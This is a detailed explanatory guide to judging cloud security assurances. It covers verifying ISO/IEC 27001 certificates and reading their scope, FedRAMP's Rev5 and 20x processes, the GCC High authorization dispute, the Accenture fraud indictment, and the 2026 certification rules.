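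An unaccredited firm can also sell certificates. These aren't necessarily fake; APMG International, for example, has openly run a non-accredited scheme. But no accreditation body has checked how an unaccredited firm audits, so buyers have to judge the firm themselves.

Certificates can also be forged. Ramaley (2024) reports in *The ISO-Burg* that the team behind CertSearch, an international database of accredited certificates, detects an estimated 20,000 fakes a year across all management-system standards. Ramaley also writes that two Middle Eastern health ministries submitted all their certificates for medical-device makers, and only half proved credible. Some of the others may have been genuine, because even in 2024 the database held only about half of the world's certificates.

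To verify a certificate, a buyer can start with the accreditation mark, which names the accreditation body. That body's website should list the certifier and show that it is accredited for ISO/IEC 27001. The buyer can then search for the company in CertSearch and compare the status and scope with the copy it received. Coverage has improved since IAF made CertSearch compulsory for certifiers. UKAS's *Activation of CertSearch account* (2024) told British certifiers to comply by 26 October 2024. UNIDO's *Elevating Quality Infrastructure for Sustainable Development* reports that 2,364 certification bodies had uploaded 2.7 million certificates, including some that were no longer valid.

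A genuine certificate can be missing from IAF CertSearch, especially if a German certifier issued it. DAkkS's *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* tells German certifiers that they don't have to upload anything. It treats ISO/IEC 27001 data as particularly sensitive and warns that publishing it without the customer's written consent may break confidentiality rules. If a certificate isn't listed, the buyer should contact the certifier and quote the certificate number. DAkkS allows certifiers to accept possession of the number as proof of a legitimate interest.

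### How many companies have one

ISO's survey for 2024 counted 96,709 valid ISO/IEC 27001 certificates covering 179,877 sites, according to GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025). The leading country, almost certainly China, which also leads by a wide margin in ISO 9001, had 33,359 certificates, about a third of the total. The United States had 4,260. The other eight countries in the top ten were Australia, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Spain, Türkiye and the United Kingdom, with between about 2,200 and 6,800 each. Mexico had 475, Brazil 373 and Canada 354.

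These figures are a poor guide to growth. The survey found 71,549 certificates in 2022, 47,291 in 2023 and then twice as many in 2024. ISO used to ask certifiers for their totals, so the count depended on how many replied. For 2024, it took the data from CertSearch instead. The count for ISO 45001, the workplace safety standard, nearly tripled in the same year, which suggests that better reporting explains much of the rise for ISO/IEC 27001 too. The German count may be too low for the same reason that German certificates can be hard to find.

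Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025*, released in October 2026, counted more than 3.28 million certificates across all the standards it covers. The survey excludes unaccredited certificates.

### A certificate for one office

Suppose a software firm bidding for the hospital group's patient-records contract sends an accredited certificate. Its scope is "customer support" at the firm's Leeds office, where 50 of its 400 staff work. The developers are in another city, and the firm rents its servers from a cloud provider.

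The certificate is relevant to one real risk, support staff's access to patient records. The ISMS should govern which of them can open records to solve a problem and what happens when one of them leaves. But the certifier hasn't audited how the developers write and test code, how the firm would restore the live database after a ransomware attack, or who else can log in to it. The certificate therefore doesn't cover a developer who resigns and keeps a working password.

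The Statement of Applicability would probably make the gap obvious. The firm could legitimately exclude secure coding for that scope because nobody in the Leeds office writes software, even though the hospital is buying the software.

Getting the developers and engineers to meet the standard is likely to cost far more than auditing them, so audit fees are probably not the main reason for such a narrow scope. In the European Accreditation example, going from 50 people to 150 adds only three audit days. The firm may have started with its easiest office and may plan to add the others. ANSI, the American standards institute, notes that the 2024 rules include requirements for audit time when a company extends its scope. The hospital could therefore make the contract conditional on an extension by a fixed date.

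The certificate that DigiCert announced in October 2026 has a much more useful scope. It covers issuing and managing digital certificates, the company's core business, across 11 countries and a remote workforce, according to *DigiCert wins ISO 27001 certification for security systems* (Sugue, 2026). But a broad scope isn't always clearer. Bureau Veritas certified an IBM corporate ISMS that "supports" the development and operation of the company's software, infrastructure, consulting and more. Someone buying a single IBM product can't tell from that wording whether the auditors examined that product.

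### What to ask for

| Request | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The full scope statement, with the list of sites | The service, or the team that runs it, is outside the scope |
| The Statement of Applicability, in the version named on the certificate | The company has excluded an important control or hasn't put it in place yet |
| The accreditation mark and the certifier's name | The certifier has no accreditation, or none for ISO/IEC 27001 |
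| The dates and the edition of the standard | The certificate has expired, or is for the 2013 edition |
| The latest audit report, or at least the open nonconformities | The auditors found faults that the company has yet to fix |

Companies revise their Statement of Applicability, so the version matters. The IBM certificate names version 3.0, dated 27 May 2026. A buyer who receives a different version should ask what changed and whether the auditors have seen it.

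The dates on a certificate also need some interpretation. IAF (2023) gave companies three years to move to the 2022 edition, and Bright Defense gives 31 October 2025 as the last day for accredited certificates under the old one. A certificate that runs for less than three years is usually not a concern. Salesforce lists one from December 2025 to January 2027, perhaps because the certifier reissued it partway through a cycle. Gaps between cycles deserve more attention. IBM was first certified in November 2015. One of its cycles expired on 29 November 2024, and the next apparently began on 6 December. A one-week gap is probably due to slow paperwork, but if the gap is several months, the buyer should ask why.

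### Compared with a SOC 2 report

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is short, and companies can publish it freely, but it contains no test results, unlike a confidential SOC 2 Type 2 report. An ISO auditor who found Illinois's two missing leaver records might record a minor nonconformity, but the certificate would not show it.

ISO auditors write detailed reports of their findings, but DAkkS notes that the certifier can't share a report with outsiders without the audited company's written consent. The hospital can ask the company for a copy, but the company can refuse.

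However, a company can lose its certificate. An ISO certifier would probably have classed the failures behind Illinois's two adverse opinions as major nonconformities, and would have had to suspend or withdraw the certificate if the department didn't correct them. A valid accredited certificate is therefore a reasonable first filter, and it is enough for a supplier that handles little sensitive data. For the patient-records system, the hospital needs to know how well particular controls worked, so it should also ask for the SOC 2 Type 2 report.

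## How to use a FedRAMP authorization

A federal agency can see much more of a provider's security than a buyer who receives an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. Before deciding whether to use a FedRAMP-authorized service, the agency can read a package of documents that describes the provider's controls, an outside assessor's test results and the weaknesses the provider has yet to fix. A private hospital can look the service up on the Marketplace, FedRAMP's public website, but it has to ask the provider for the package because FedRAMP shares packages only within the federal government.

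Most current authorizations come from a process called Rev5, after the fifth revision of the government's catalogue of security controls. FedRAMP is replacing it with a scheme called 20x. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, the program will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027, but existing ones will stay active until at least the end of 2028. Agencies will therefore be reading Rev5 packages for some time.

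### The Rev5 process

The provider starts by drawing a boundary around the systems that handle or protect federal data. Assessors test only what is inside the boundary, just as they test only what is in the scope of a SOC 2 report. The provider also picks an impact level based on how much harm a breach or an outage could do. The definitions and shares in the table come from *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

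| Impact level | Harm if security fails | Controls in the Rev5 baseline | Share of major agencies' authorizations, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | 156 | 7% |
| Moderate | Serious | 323 | 76% |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | 410 | 17% |

The Low share includes a lighter version for simple software that stores no personal data. In May 2026 FedRAMP replaced the three levels with certification classes A to D.

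The controls come from SP 800-53, a catalogue written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A SOC 2 auditor tests the controls that the company has chosen, but a FedRAMP provider has to work from the government's list. Many controls in the catalogue contain blanks. For example, one requires an organisation to disable a leaver's access within a set time but doesn't specify the time. Under Rev5, FedRAMP filled in many of these blanks, so a provider couldn't leave out the deadline the way the Illinois department did in 2020–21. The provider explains how it meets each control in its system security plan.

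Next, the provider hires a third-party assessment organization (3PAO), a firm recognised by FedRAMP. Many providers begin with an optional readiness assessment, which can earn them a "FedRAMP Ready" listing on the Marketplace. For the full assessment, the 3PAO writes a test plan and tests the system while the provider's developers leave it unchanged. It then reports every risk it found and recommends for or against approval. The provider responds with a "plan of action and milestones", which lists the weaknesses and a date for fixing each one.

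The provider also needs a sponsor, a federal agency willing to be the first to authorize the service. Once the sponsor and provider agree on a schedule, the Marketplace can list the service as "In Process", before the 3PAO has started the full tests. After the assessment, the agency reviews the package and can ask for more testing. If it accepts the risk, a senior official signs an authorization to operate (ATO).

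FedRAMP examines the package only after that, in what it calls a "cursory review". Its staff check that the package is complete and that every weakness appears consistently across the documents, and they can ask the provider to close technical gaps. They don't repeat the assessor's tests. If they are satisfied, the Marketplace listing changes to show FedRAMP's approval, and other agencies can ask to see the package.

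Every month after approval, the provider sends its agency customers an updated list of weaknesses and the raw results of its vulnerability scans. A 3PAO reassesses the service every year. The monthly reports are more current than a SOC 2 report, which a customer may read months after the audit period ended, but they help only if someone at the agency reads them. The sponsor isn't responsible for monitoring the service for other agencies. A service can stay on the Marketplace after losing its last agency customer, but FedRAMP then adds a note that no federal agency is monitoring it.

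### The Joint Authorization Board and the 2022 law

Until 2024 a provider could apply to the Joint Authorization Board instead of finding a sponsor. The board consisted of the three chief information officers who had governed FedRAMP since 2011. The provider submitted a business case, and the board gave priority to services that agencies were already using or were likely to want. This route required a readiness assessment. The board's reviewers went through the package in depth with the provider and the assessor before the board issued a provisional authorization.

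FedRAMP had no law of its own until December 2022, when Congress passed the FedRAMP Authorization Act. The Act replaced the old FedRAMP board with a new one. It also directed agencies to presume that the assessment in a FedRAMP package is adequate for their own decisions, so that they would stop repeating one another's work. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) implemented the law on 25 July 2024 with memorandum M-24-15, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024), which gave all agencies 180 days to bring their policies into line.

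Closing the board's route left some providers partway through authorization. In a September 2024 letter, the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability (2024) complained of "indefinite uncertainty and monitoring costs" for companies that had already begun. The committee had asked about this problem ten months earlier, and officials had replied that they were working on a transition that would minimise disruption.

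### FedRAMP's approval and the agency's ATO

In 2026, FedRAMP stopped calling its approval an "authorization" because the word had misled people. It wrote that "far too many people both inside and outside government" had mistaken an authorization for a blanket acceptance of risk across the whole federal government. According to FedRAMP, a sponsor that issues an ATO accepts the risk only for its own use of the service, in its own system.

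It makes sense to keep the decisions separate because a service that is safe enough for campsite bookings may not be safe enough for witness statements. FedRAMP can't know which of these an agency will store, who will have accounts, or whether staff will switch on the security settings. The agency knows all of this, and it answers to the public if the data leaks.

But someone still has to judge whether the provider's security is good enough, and officials have described FedRAMP's role in that very differently. M-24-15 called for an "expert program" that could check providers' security claims. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, has since described a narrower role. It told ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, that FedRAMP exists "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure that agencies have enough information to decide for themselves.

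GSA's version is consistent with the law on ATOs, but it depends on agencies having people who can read a package of this size critically, and many don't have them. Five of the six agencies that GAO questioned said they lacked the money, staff or time to sponsor an authorization. An agency with those shortages will be tempted to treat the presumption of adequacy as enough reason to authorize a service, when it covers only the quality of the assessment.

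### What the Government Accountability Office found

The 24 largest agencies increased their use of FedRAMP from a combined 390 authorizations in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019 and 1,478 in April 2023. But in a December 2019 report, GAO found that 15 of the 24 didn't always use the program, and that one of these was using 90 cloud services FedRAMP had not authorized. Nine agencies reported still using such services in the last three months of 2022, and GAO partly blamed OMB for not monitoring agencies. Officials at Veterans Affairs and the Treasury told GAO that their departments had used services without FedRAMP's approval because of specialised needs, or because the services were in use before FedRAMP existed.

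GAO could not establish what an authorization costs because hardly anyone had kept track. Agencies' estimates for sponsoring one service ran from about $12,000 to $706,000. Eight providers reported costs between $300,000 and $3.7 million, but they counted different things. One estimate of $367,000 covered only the assessor, while another of $3 million also included staff, contractors and changes to the provider's systems. These figures come from a small group of agencies and providers, so they are a better guide to the range of costs than to the typical cost. GAO concluded that OMB would be unable to tell whether its reforms were saving money.

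In the interviews, four agencies complained that some providers arrived unprepared, with incomplete documents. Two providers found that 3PAOs interpreted the same requirements differently. Four providers had trouble finding a sponsor, because agencies wanted to use their services but didn't want the expense of authorizing them first. The sponsor does the hardest review and later agencies benefit from it, so the sponsor has little reason to look more closely than its own use requires.

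According to ProPublica, GAO also found around 2020 that agencies' reviews were sometimes poor, and FedRAMP went on to authorize many of the packages despite missing details. A former reviewer told ProPublica that FedRAMP then started to examine new packages more closely. Microsoft's was one of the next packages it received.

### Microsoft GCC High

Government Community Cloud High, or GCC High, is a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. In March 2026 ProPublica published an investigation into how GCC High got its authorization, based on internal FedRAMP documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors, some of them anonymous.

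The Justice Department was the first agency to authorize GCC High. Melinda Rogers, then its deputy chief information officer, approved the service in early 2020 and soon deployed it across the department. Her decision also put GCC High on the Marketplace as "in process".

The package reached FedRAMP that April, and reviewers noticed that it had no adequate data-flow diagrams. These diagrams show how data moves between servers and where the system encrypts and decrypts it. Without them, reviewers can't tell whether an intruder could read the data somewhere along the way. Microsoft said that producing diagrams for every service in GCC High would be too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with email, Exchange Online. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that didn't show where encryption began and ended. FedRAMP supplied a template showing the detail it wanted,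 but former reviewers said they never got that detail, even for email. They also said that Amazon and Google routinely provided it.

Microsoft's paid assessors had doubts too, according to one former reviewer. FedRAMP knew that a 3PAO might hesitate to criticise the company paying it, so it encouraged assessors to share concerns in confidence. In 2020 two firms, Coalfire and its replacement, Kratos, reportedly told FedRAMP in this way that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed from Microsoft. Kratos's official assessment still recommended GCC High. FedRAMP later put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can end in loss of accreditation, because it thought the firm should have pushed Microsoft harder.

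The review dragged on until 2023. That summer, Chinese state hackers broke into GCC, the cheaper version of the service, and stole emails from senior officials, including the commerce secretary. After a call from the White House, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, concluded that the White House would back him in holding Microsoft to the same standard as everyone else. In October he ended the talks. He wrote to Microsoft that his staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions, and still could not see how the company encrypted all of its data. If Microsoft wanted an authorization, it would have to start again.

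Microsoft turned to its customer, the Justice Department, for help. A department official told ProPublica that John Bergin, who handled FedRAMP for Microsoft, asked the department to "throw around our weight". At a meeting that December, Bergin argued that FedRAMP should accept the findings of the department and the assessor. Rogers, by then the department's chief information officer, sat next to him and criticised FedRAMP's work. Former officials said she kept pressing for approval. Microsoft hired her in 2025, and a spokesperson said there was "absolutely no connection" between the job and her decisions on GCC High.

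In 2024 a new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review with a different team, which set aside the argument over diagrams and looked at whatever evidence Microsoft could offer. The team reviewed only two services, Exchange Online and Teams, but found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. It reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". It noted that a refusal would affect the agencies already using GCC High, and decided that an authorization with conditions was the "better value".

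FedRAMP authorized GCC High on 26 December 2024. It attached a cover report that set out the deficiencies, warned of unknown risks and advised agencies to review the package carefully.

Microsoft told ProPublica that it had supplied "comprehensive documentation" throughout, had never received the reviewers' final criticisms and had since met the conditions of its authorization. Bergin called the team's conclusions "pretty damning" when ProPublica read them to him. He admitted that there was "always something missing" from the diagrams, but blamed FedRAMP for having no standard for drawing them. He also thought FedRAMP should have taken its doubts to Kratos, since FedRAMP approved the assessors.

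Kratos stood by its assessment. It said Microsoft had submitted all the diagrams FedRAMP required, and it denied that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet. It described its talks with FedRAMP as ordinary collaboration. It disagreed with the corrective action plan but gave some of its assessors more training. Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions.

GSA did not respond to the questions about GCC High. It said FedRAMP had made "significant reforms" since 2020, and that an assessor with a concern should include it in the formal findings, where the provider has a chance to fix the problem. It also denied that FedRAMP's system creates an inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors.

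Bergin has a point about the diagrams, because a program that rejects a document should be able to describe an acceptable one. But the template weakens his case, and so does the fact that the second team set the diagrams aside and still couldn't get a clear view of the system. The reviewers' findings were mostly about missing evidence. ProPublica doesn't trace any breach to the gaps in the diagrams, and GCC High's encryption may be sound, but FedRAMP didn't know whether it was when it approved the service.

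The decision to authorize GCC High is hard to defend even on GSA's modest account of FedRAMP's job, which is to give agencies enough information to make up their own minds. The reviewers had written that the missing documentation would "impair the ability to make informed risk decisions", so GCC High should have failed by that standard.

### Why refusal became so costly

The rules let agencies use GCC High while FedRAMP was still reviewing it. In April 2020, a refusal would have been awkward for Microsoft and for one department that had just adopted the service. By late 2024, it would have disrupted several agencies, as well as defence contractors, which Pentagon rules required to use cloud services that met FedRAMP's standards. Each new customer made refusal more disruptive without giving the reviewers more evidence about the encryption.

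Other agencies took the Justice Department's ATO as a sign that GCC High met federal standards, and Microsoft sold the service to companies such as Boeing as meeting FedRAMP's requirements. A prospective customer in 2023 would have seen a long list of respectable users and might reasonably have assumed that many of them had checked the service themselves. Much of their confidence probably rested on a single Justice Department review and the assessor's report it relied on.

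Delay therefore hurt Microsoft less than it would have hurt a provider with no customers. Bergin complained that the wait was holding back sales, and some contractors worried about their compliance, but Microsoft could keep selling, and its bargaining position improved each year. A small company would probably have had to produce the diagrams or give up.

FedRAMP had an argument for approving GCC High. The agencies using it weren't going to move their email quickly, and an authorization with conditions gave FedRAMP some leverage over Microsoft in the meantime. But GCC High ended up with the same status as services that had satisfied their reviewers, while the warning was in the authorization package. An agency official who opened the package would see the warning, whereas a defence contractor, who has no right to FedRAMP's copy, might not.

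A deadline would have helped by making FedRAMP decide while few agencies depended on the service. For example, the program could have removed any service from the "in process" list after, say, a year without answers to its questions. Agencies could also hold back sensitive data until the review is over.

### The Accenture indictment

The GCC High reviewers knew that information was missing, but a provider can also submit a complete package that is false. Federal prosecutors say this happened with a cloud platform used by the US Army. In December 2025 a grand jury indicted Danielle Hillmer, a former senior manager at a government contractor, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025). The indictment doesn't name the company, but Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading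 feds on cloud platform’s security* (2025) identified it as Accenture Federal Services.

Hillmer faces two counts of wire fraud, one of major fraud and two of obstructing a federal audit. *United States v. Hillmer*, a June 2026 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, summarises the allegations. Prosecutors say she misled assessors and officials between March 2020 and November 2021 to win and keep a FedRAMP High authorization and work for the Army. Security plans allegedly described controls such as multi-factor authentication as "fully implemented" when they weren't. According to the indictment, a colleague had warned her repeatedly, and an outside firm, Kratos, had told her that more than 100 controls and readiness requirements were not properly in place. Prosecutors also accuse her of telling others to hide the true state of the system during demonstrations.

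Hillmer has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged Accenture, which told ProPublica that it "proactively brought this matter to the government's attention". On 17 June 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan denied Hillmer's request for a more detailed list of the alleged false statements, finding that prosecutors had told Hillmer enough to prepare for trial. By then they had given the defence more than 17 million pages of documents.

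No court has tested the allegations. If they are true, the case exposes a weakness in any review that checks whether a package is complete and consistent, since false statements can be both. An assessor can find out whether a system requires a security key by trying to log in without one, but not by reading a plan or a slide.

### What to read before issuing an ATO

Suppose a federal health agency wants to buy a patient-records service that FedRAMP has approved. Its security staff can start with the FedRAMP Marketplace, which since July 2026 has shown each service's certification history and whether the service is under a corrective action plan or "in remediation". A service can be "in remediation" for something as basic as its provider not answering email. In a test that July, FedRAMP (2026) emailed the security contact for every service, and the providers of ten never replied, despite several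 reminders. Those services now face losing their certification.

The listing also shows which of the provider's services the certification covers. If a salesperson calls a product "FedRAMP compliant" or "FedRAMP equivalent", the agency should still look for the listing, because FedRAMP's *Agency Authorization Playbook* recognises neither term.

The best documents to read first in the package are FedRAMP's own review report and any cover report. They are short compared with the rest, and one contained the warnings about GCC High. The agency should check whether the provider has dealt with each follow-up action they list. Another agency's ATO letter is less useful, because that agency accepted the risk for a different system and perhaps for less sensitive data.

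Next, the staff could check the boundary and the data flows by following a single patient's record from a nurse's browser to the database and the backup, noting at each step whether it is encrypted and who runs the server. If the record passes through a system outside the boundary, the assessor probably hasn't tested that system. If nobody can trace the route, the agency has the same problem that FedRAMP had with Microsoft. The staff could also check the diagram against the Marketplace's list of outside services that the product depends on. The list, added in November 2026, separates suppliers with a FedRAMP certification from those without one.

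The agency should also ask who maintains the service and from where. In 2025 Justice Department officials learned from a ProPublica article that engineers in China were helping to maintain Microsoft's government cloud systems, although the department barred non-US citizens from such work. Microsoft's security plan hadn't mentioned foreign engineers. The company said it had told Justice officials about them before 2020, and it has since ended the practice in government systems. A reader who looks only for errors in a plan will miss an omission like this, so it helps to list the agency's own rules first and check the documents for each one.

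The agency should spend more time on the 3PAO's assessment report than on the provider's plan, because the report contains the evidence about the claims in the plan. For the controls that matter most, the agency should check what the assessor did. For example, to test whether leavers lose their access, the assessor may have compared accounts with a list of people who had left, or only read a policy and interviewed a manager. The agency should also look for anything the assessor couldn't test. At the meeting where the assessor presents its results, the agency can ask whether the provider supplied everything the assessor requested. The answer may reveal reservations that the assessor hasn't put in writing.

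Agencies need to recheck deadlines as packages move to FedRAMP's 2026 rules, which remove most of the values FedRAMP used to set and let providers choose their own. One provider might disable a departing employee's account within an hour, and another within a week. The rules also let providers decide where to use government-validated encryption, as long as they document it, so a health agency has to confirm that its provider uses it for patient records.

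The list of open weaknesses shows how the provider handles flaws after the assessment. The number of entries matters less than their age and severity. A serious flaw that has missed three repair dates is a worse sign than 20 minor ones found last month. FedRAMP has replaced the "plan of action and milestones" with a list of "accepted weaknesses", remarking that providers mostly used the plans to live with flaws for long periods. The agency has to decide whether it also accepts each weakness. Six months of monitoring reports will show whether the list is getting shorter.

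The rules that FedRAMP (2026) published in June require an agency to review the provider's secure configuration guide and apply the relevant settings. Each setting needs a named person responsible for it, as do the customer controls in a SOC 2 report.

An agency that finds gaps can ask the provider to explain anything in the package. It can't demand extra documents unless the head of the agency, or a delegate, decides that there is a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. This rule protects providers from dozens of agencies each sending their own questionnaire, but an agency about to store millions of patient records should easily be able to show a need.

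The agency can approve the service with limits. The official who signs the ATO could allow it for appointment bookings now, with an expiry date, and hold back medical records until the provider has fixed specific weaknesses. Such limits are much easier to set before the whole agency depends on the service.

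## What changes when FedRAMP checks running systems instead of documents

A Rev5 security plan describes what a provider intended when it was written. The provider's engineers may change the system that same day, and an agency reading the plan a year later can't tell from the text whether they did. FedRAMP wrote in explaining its 2026 rules that certification should depend on the outcomes of a provider's decisions, and that "their plans are not particularly relevant". Under 20x, the replacement for Rev5 that GSA announced in March 2025, FedRAMP asks providers for measurements from the live service.

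### One indicator, with the old evidence and the new

Providers report these measurements against Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of results a secure service should achieve. The current list, FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), has 46 indicators in ten groups, covering subjects such as user accounts, backups and suppliers. Until May 2026 there were 60. According to FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026), ten became ordinary rules and mergers account for the other four, so the shorter list doesn't mean much less work. Providers must also follow more than 150 other rules.

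Under one indicator, users should log in without a password where feasible, and otherwise with a strong password and phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication (MFA). MFA requires a second proof of identity, and the phishing-resistant kind, such as a security key, doesn't work on a fake login page.

In Fed Gov Today's *FedRAMP 20x Is Recasting Compliance as Continuous Trust*, FedRAMP chief of staff Ryan Hoesing used multi-factor authentication (MFA) to explain the change. Under the old approach, an assessor might ask whether the MFA setting was on and accept a screenshot as proof. But the screenshot shows only that the setting was on at one moment during the audit. Hoesing would rather know what percentage of logins go through MFA each day.

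Suppose a patient-records service has 20,000 logins a day. One script could read the login system's settings every night and list any account that can still log in with only a password. A second could count how many of the day's logins used MFA. If the first script finds no such accounts but the second finds that 99% of logins used MFA, then 200 logins didn't use it, perhaps because they came through an old connection that the setting doesn't cover. The provider's engineers would know to look for that connection, whereas an assessor who had only a screenshot of the settings would not.

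The example has two scripts because FedRAMP's (2026) rules for Class C, the successor to the Moderate level, require at least two automated methods for each indicator. The provider supplies the evidence in JSON, which an agency's software can read directly, and must check the whole package within the seven days before applying. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) also requires the provider to summarise each metric over the past 30 days and over a period of up to a year, so fixing problems just before an assessment helps less than it used to.

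Counting every login also avoids the sampling problem in SOC 2.

An outside assessor still has to examine the service in the three months before the application, and FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires another assessment at least once a year. The assessor has to verify that the provider's measures show it meets the indicator and that the automation is accurate. Schellman, an audit firm, says its assessors now read scripts and code live with the provider instead of requesting evidence in advance.

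### The pilots

FedRAMP ran the first pilot from April to September 2025, for services at the Low level. In July, FedRAMP (2025) announced the first four approvals, for Flock Safety, Infusion Points, Meridian Knowledge Solutions and Vanta. According to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*, FedRAMP received 26 complete submissions and finished reviewing 13 of them before the pilot ended. The quality of the submissions ranged from "extremely high" to "terribly confusing". Demand was higher than FedRAMP had expected, and a government shutdown then stopped its meetings with providers for six weeks.

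The second pilot ran from 18 November 2025 to the end of March 2026 and tested the indicators at the Moderate level. FedRAMP limited entry to companies that had passed the first pilot, AI products it was prioritising, and a few kinds of service it considered critical. The agency counted 14 qualifying submissions (FedRAMP, 2026). It granted the first approvals on 6 March and six more by 27 April.

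On 2 November 2026, FedRAMP announced the first Class C certification under the finished rules, awarded to Perplexity, an AI search company assessed by 360 Advanced (2026). *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported that nearly 100 more products had started the process.

Buyers should check whether a 20x certification dates from a pilot. The Marketplace has shown this since 21 October. FedRAMP says agencies already use the pilot products widely, but admits it lacks the data to prove it.

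### The Consolidated Rules for 2026

FedRAMP released the Consolidated Rules for 2026 on 24 June, and they took effect on 4 July. The table shows the four certification classes, with counts from Will.

| Class | Former level | Full 20x certifications, early November 2026 | Pilot 20x certifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (new entry level) | 7 | None |
| B | Low | None | 12 |
| C | Moderate | 1 | About 14 |
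| D | High | None | None |

Class A is for low-risk trials. Class C suits ordinary services that a whole agency might use, and Class D is for mission-critical ones, according to Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls*. So far, a provider can get Class D only through Rev5, with an agency sponsoring it. FedRAMP proposed requirements for a 20x pilot at that level in October.

Under 20x, a provider can apply to FedRAMP directly, without a sponsor. This drew many sellers of compliance software to the first pilot, where they were the largest group of applicants. However, a Rev5 sponsor also read the package, sometimes more carefully than anyone else. Without a sponsor, FedRAMP may be the only government office that examines a service before it is certified.

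The rules also change which security incidents providers must report after certification, and how quickly. According to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, providers used to have one hour to report any incident. Now the deadline depends on the service's class and the incident's severity. A serious incident in a Class D service requires a first notice within 15 minutes, while a minimal one in Class A or B can wait until the next business day. Since no 20x service is in Class D yet, the 15-minute deadline will at first affect only Rev5 services. Providers also have fewer incidents to report, because the rules now cover only those "likely" to affect the confidentiality or integrity of federal data, not those that merely might.

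Providers used to give agencies 30 days' notice before any significant change. Now they need to give advance notice only of "transformative" changes, which carry security risks that need a fresh assessment. They can report smaller changes afterwards and don't have to report routine ones. This suits companies that update their software every day, but the provider decides which category a change belongs in. Reports to agencies also become quarterly instead of monthly, so an agency that doesn't look at the automated data may learn of some problems later than it did under Rev5.

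Rev5 will overlap with 20x until at least the end of 2028, so agencies will have to read both kinds of package.

### The Security Inbox Test

In 2025 FedRAMP tried to contact providers about an emergency directive from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Many never got the messages because they had neglected their inboxes and ticketing systems. FedRAMP then required providers to keep a working security inbox and began testing it every quarter.

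On 9 March 2026, FedRAMP sent the first test to all 635 services on its list. Its *Testing Readiness* (2026) reports that 80% responded, so about 127 did not. The response rate was 88% for High services and 77% for Moderate ones. In the third test, in July, 652 services responded and ten did not. Those ten included products from CGI Federal and Accenture Federal Services, both large government contractors.

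The main difference was probably the penalty. The grace period had ended on 1 July, and FedRAMP warned the ten that it would revoke their certifications in August if they didn't send a plan to fix the problem. Practice and reminders must have helped too. FedRAMP wrote to sales contacts and asked agency customers to track down the missing providers. The 652 include some that replied late.

Answering an email is an easy test, but the results are good evidence because FedRAMP chose the test and applied it to every provider. On the March form, FedRAMP also asked providers about a new rule on secure configuration guides. Of those who responded, 91% said they already met it, but this figure is self-reported.

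### What FedRAMP accepts from SOC 2 and ISO 27001

Many companies that want federal customers already have a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. In January 2026, FedRAMP's *RFC-0022 Leveraging External Frameworks* proposed letting them use these to get temporary approval for trials. The reason was cost, since a service with 500 users at $10 a month each earns $60,000 a year from an agency, and the profit on that would pay only a fraction of one security engineer's salary. The proposal listed six acceptable reviews, including SOC 2 Type II, ISO/IEC 27001 and the Pentagon's scheme for its contractors.

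FedRAMP published its decision on 3 March in notice NTC-0007, *Initial Outcome from RFC-0022 Leveraging External Frameworks* (2026). It would start with SOC 2 Type II, the review agencies used most often for trials, and accept it only for Class A. Commenters had warned about the quality of SOC 2 audits. FedRAMP replied that it knew of these concerns, but that Class A was for low-risk trials and providers would need a stricter assessment to go further. It gave Class A providers two years to schedule one. FedRAMP also stated that "no reciprocity is intended or will be granted."

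Under its final rules, FedRAMP (2026) accepts a SOC 2 Type II report, an approval from GovRAMP (a similar program for state governments) or earlier Rev5 work, provided it is no more than 12 months old. It does not accept ISO/IEC 27001. FedRAMP gave no specific reason for this in its notice and said it would add frameworks gradually, depending partly on demand. An ISO certificate would also be hard to use in the same way because it contains no test results.

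To get Class A, a provider must submit its complete SOC 2 report and explain how it meets seven of the 46 indicators, including those on logins, account management and encryption. According to the rules, just writing "see SOC 2 report" is "not particularly helpful". An assessor doesn't have to check the explanations before the provider submits them. Files.com, a file-transfer company, based its Class A certification on its SOC 2 Type II report, as it explains in *Files.com FedRAMP Certified*.

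A private hospital that sees "FedRAMP Certified" in a sales presentation therefore needs to ask which class of certification the service holds. The January proposal advised everyone except the agency officials who sign ATOs to treat a service at the entry level "as if it does NOT have a FedRAMP authorization". That is still sensible advice for private buyers, who should rely on the SOC 2 report itself.

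### Whether this ends checkbox compliance

In its recap of the second pilot, FedRAMP claimed that the new approach frees security teams from "the tyranny of checkbox compliance and performative security". This is mostly right for settings that software can read. If an engineer accidentally exposes a database to the internet one night, a script can catch it the next morning. An annual assessment would catch it only if the database was still exposed when the assessor looked.

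Providers choose what to measure. FedRAMP describes its guidance on the indicators as "intentionally vague" because services differ so much, and it usually sets no target numbers. Suppose one provider counts only its office staff's logins and reports that 100% used MFA. A competitor also counts contractors and emergency accounts, and reports 99.2%. The second provider probably knows more about its own security, but it looks worse. FedRAMP tells providers that they are competing to have the best metrics. This could work well if agencies ask what each percentage leaves out, but if they only compare the percentages, providers will benefit from measuring less.

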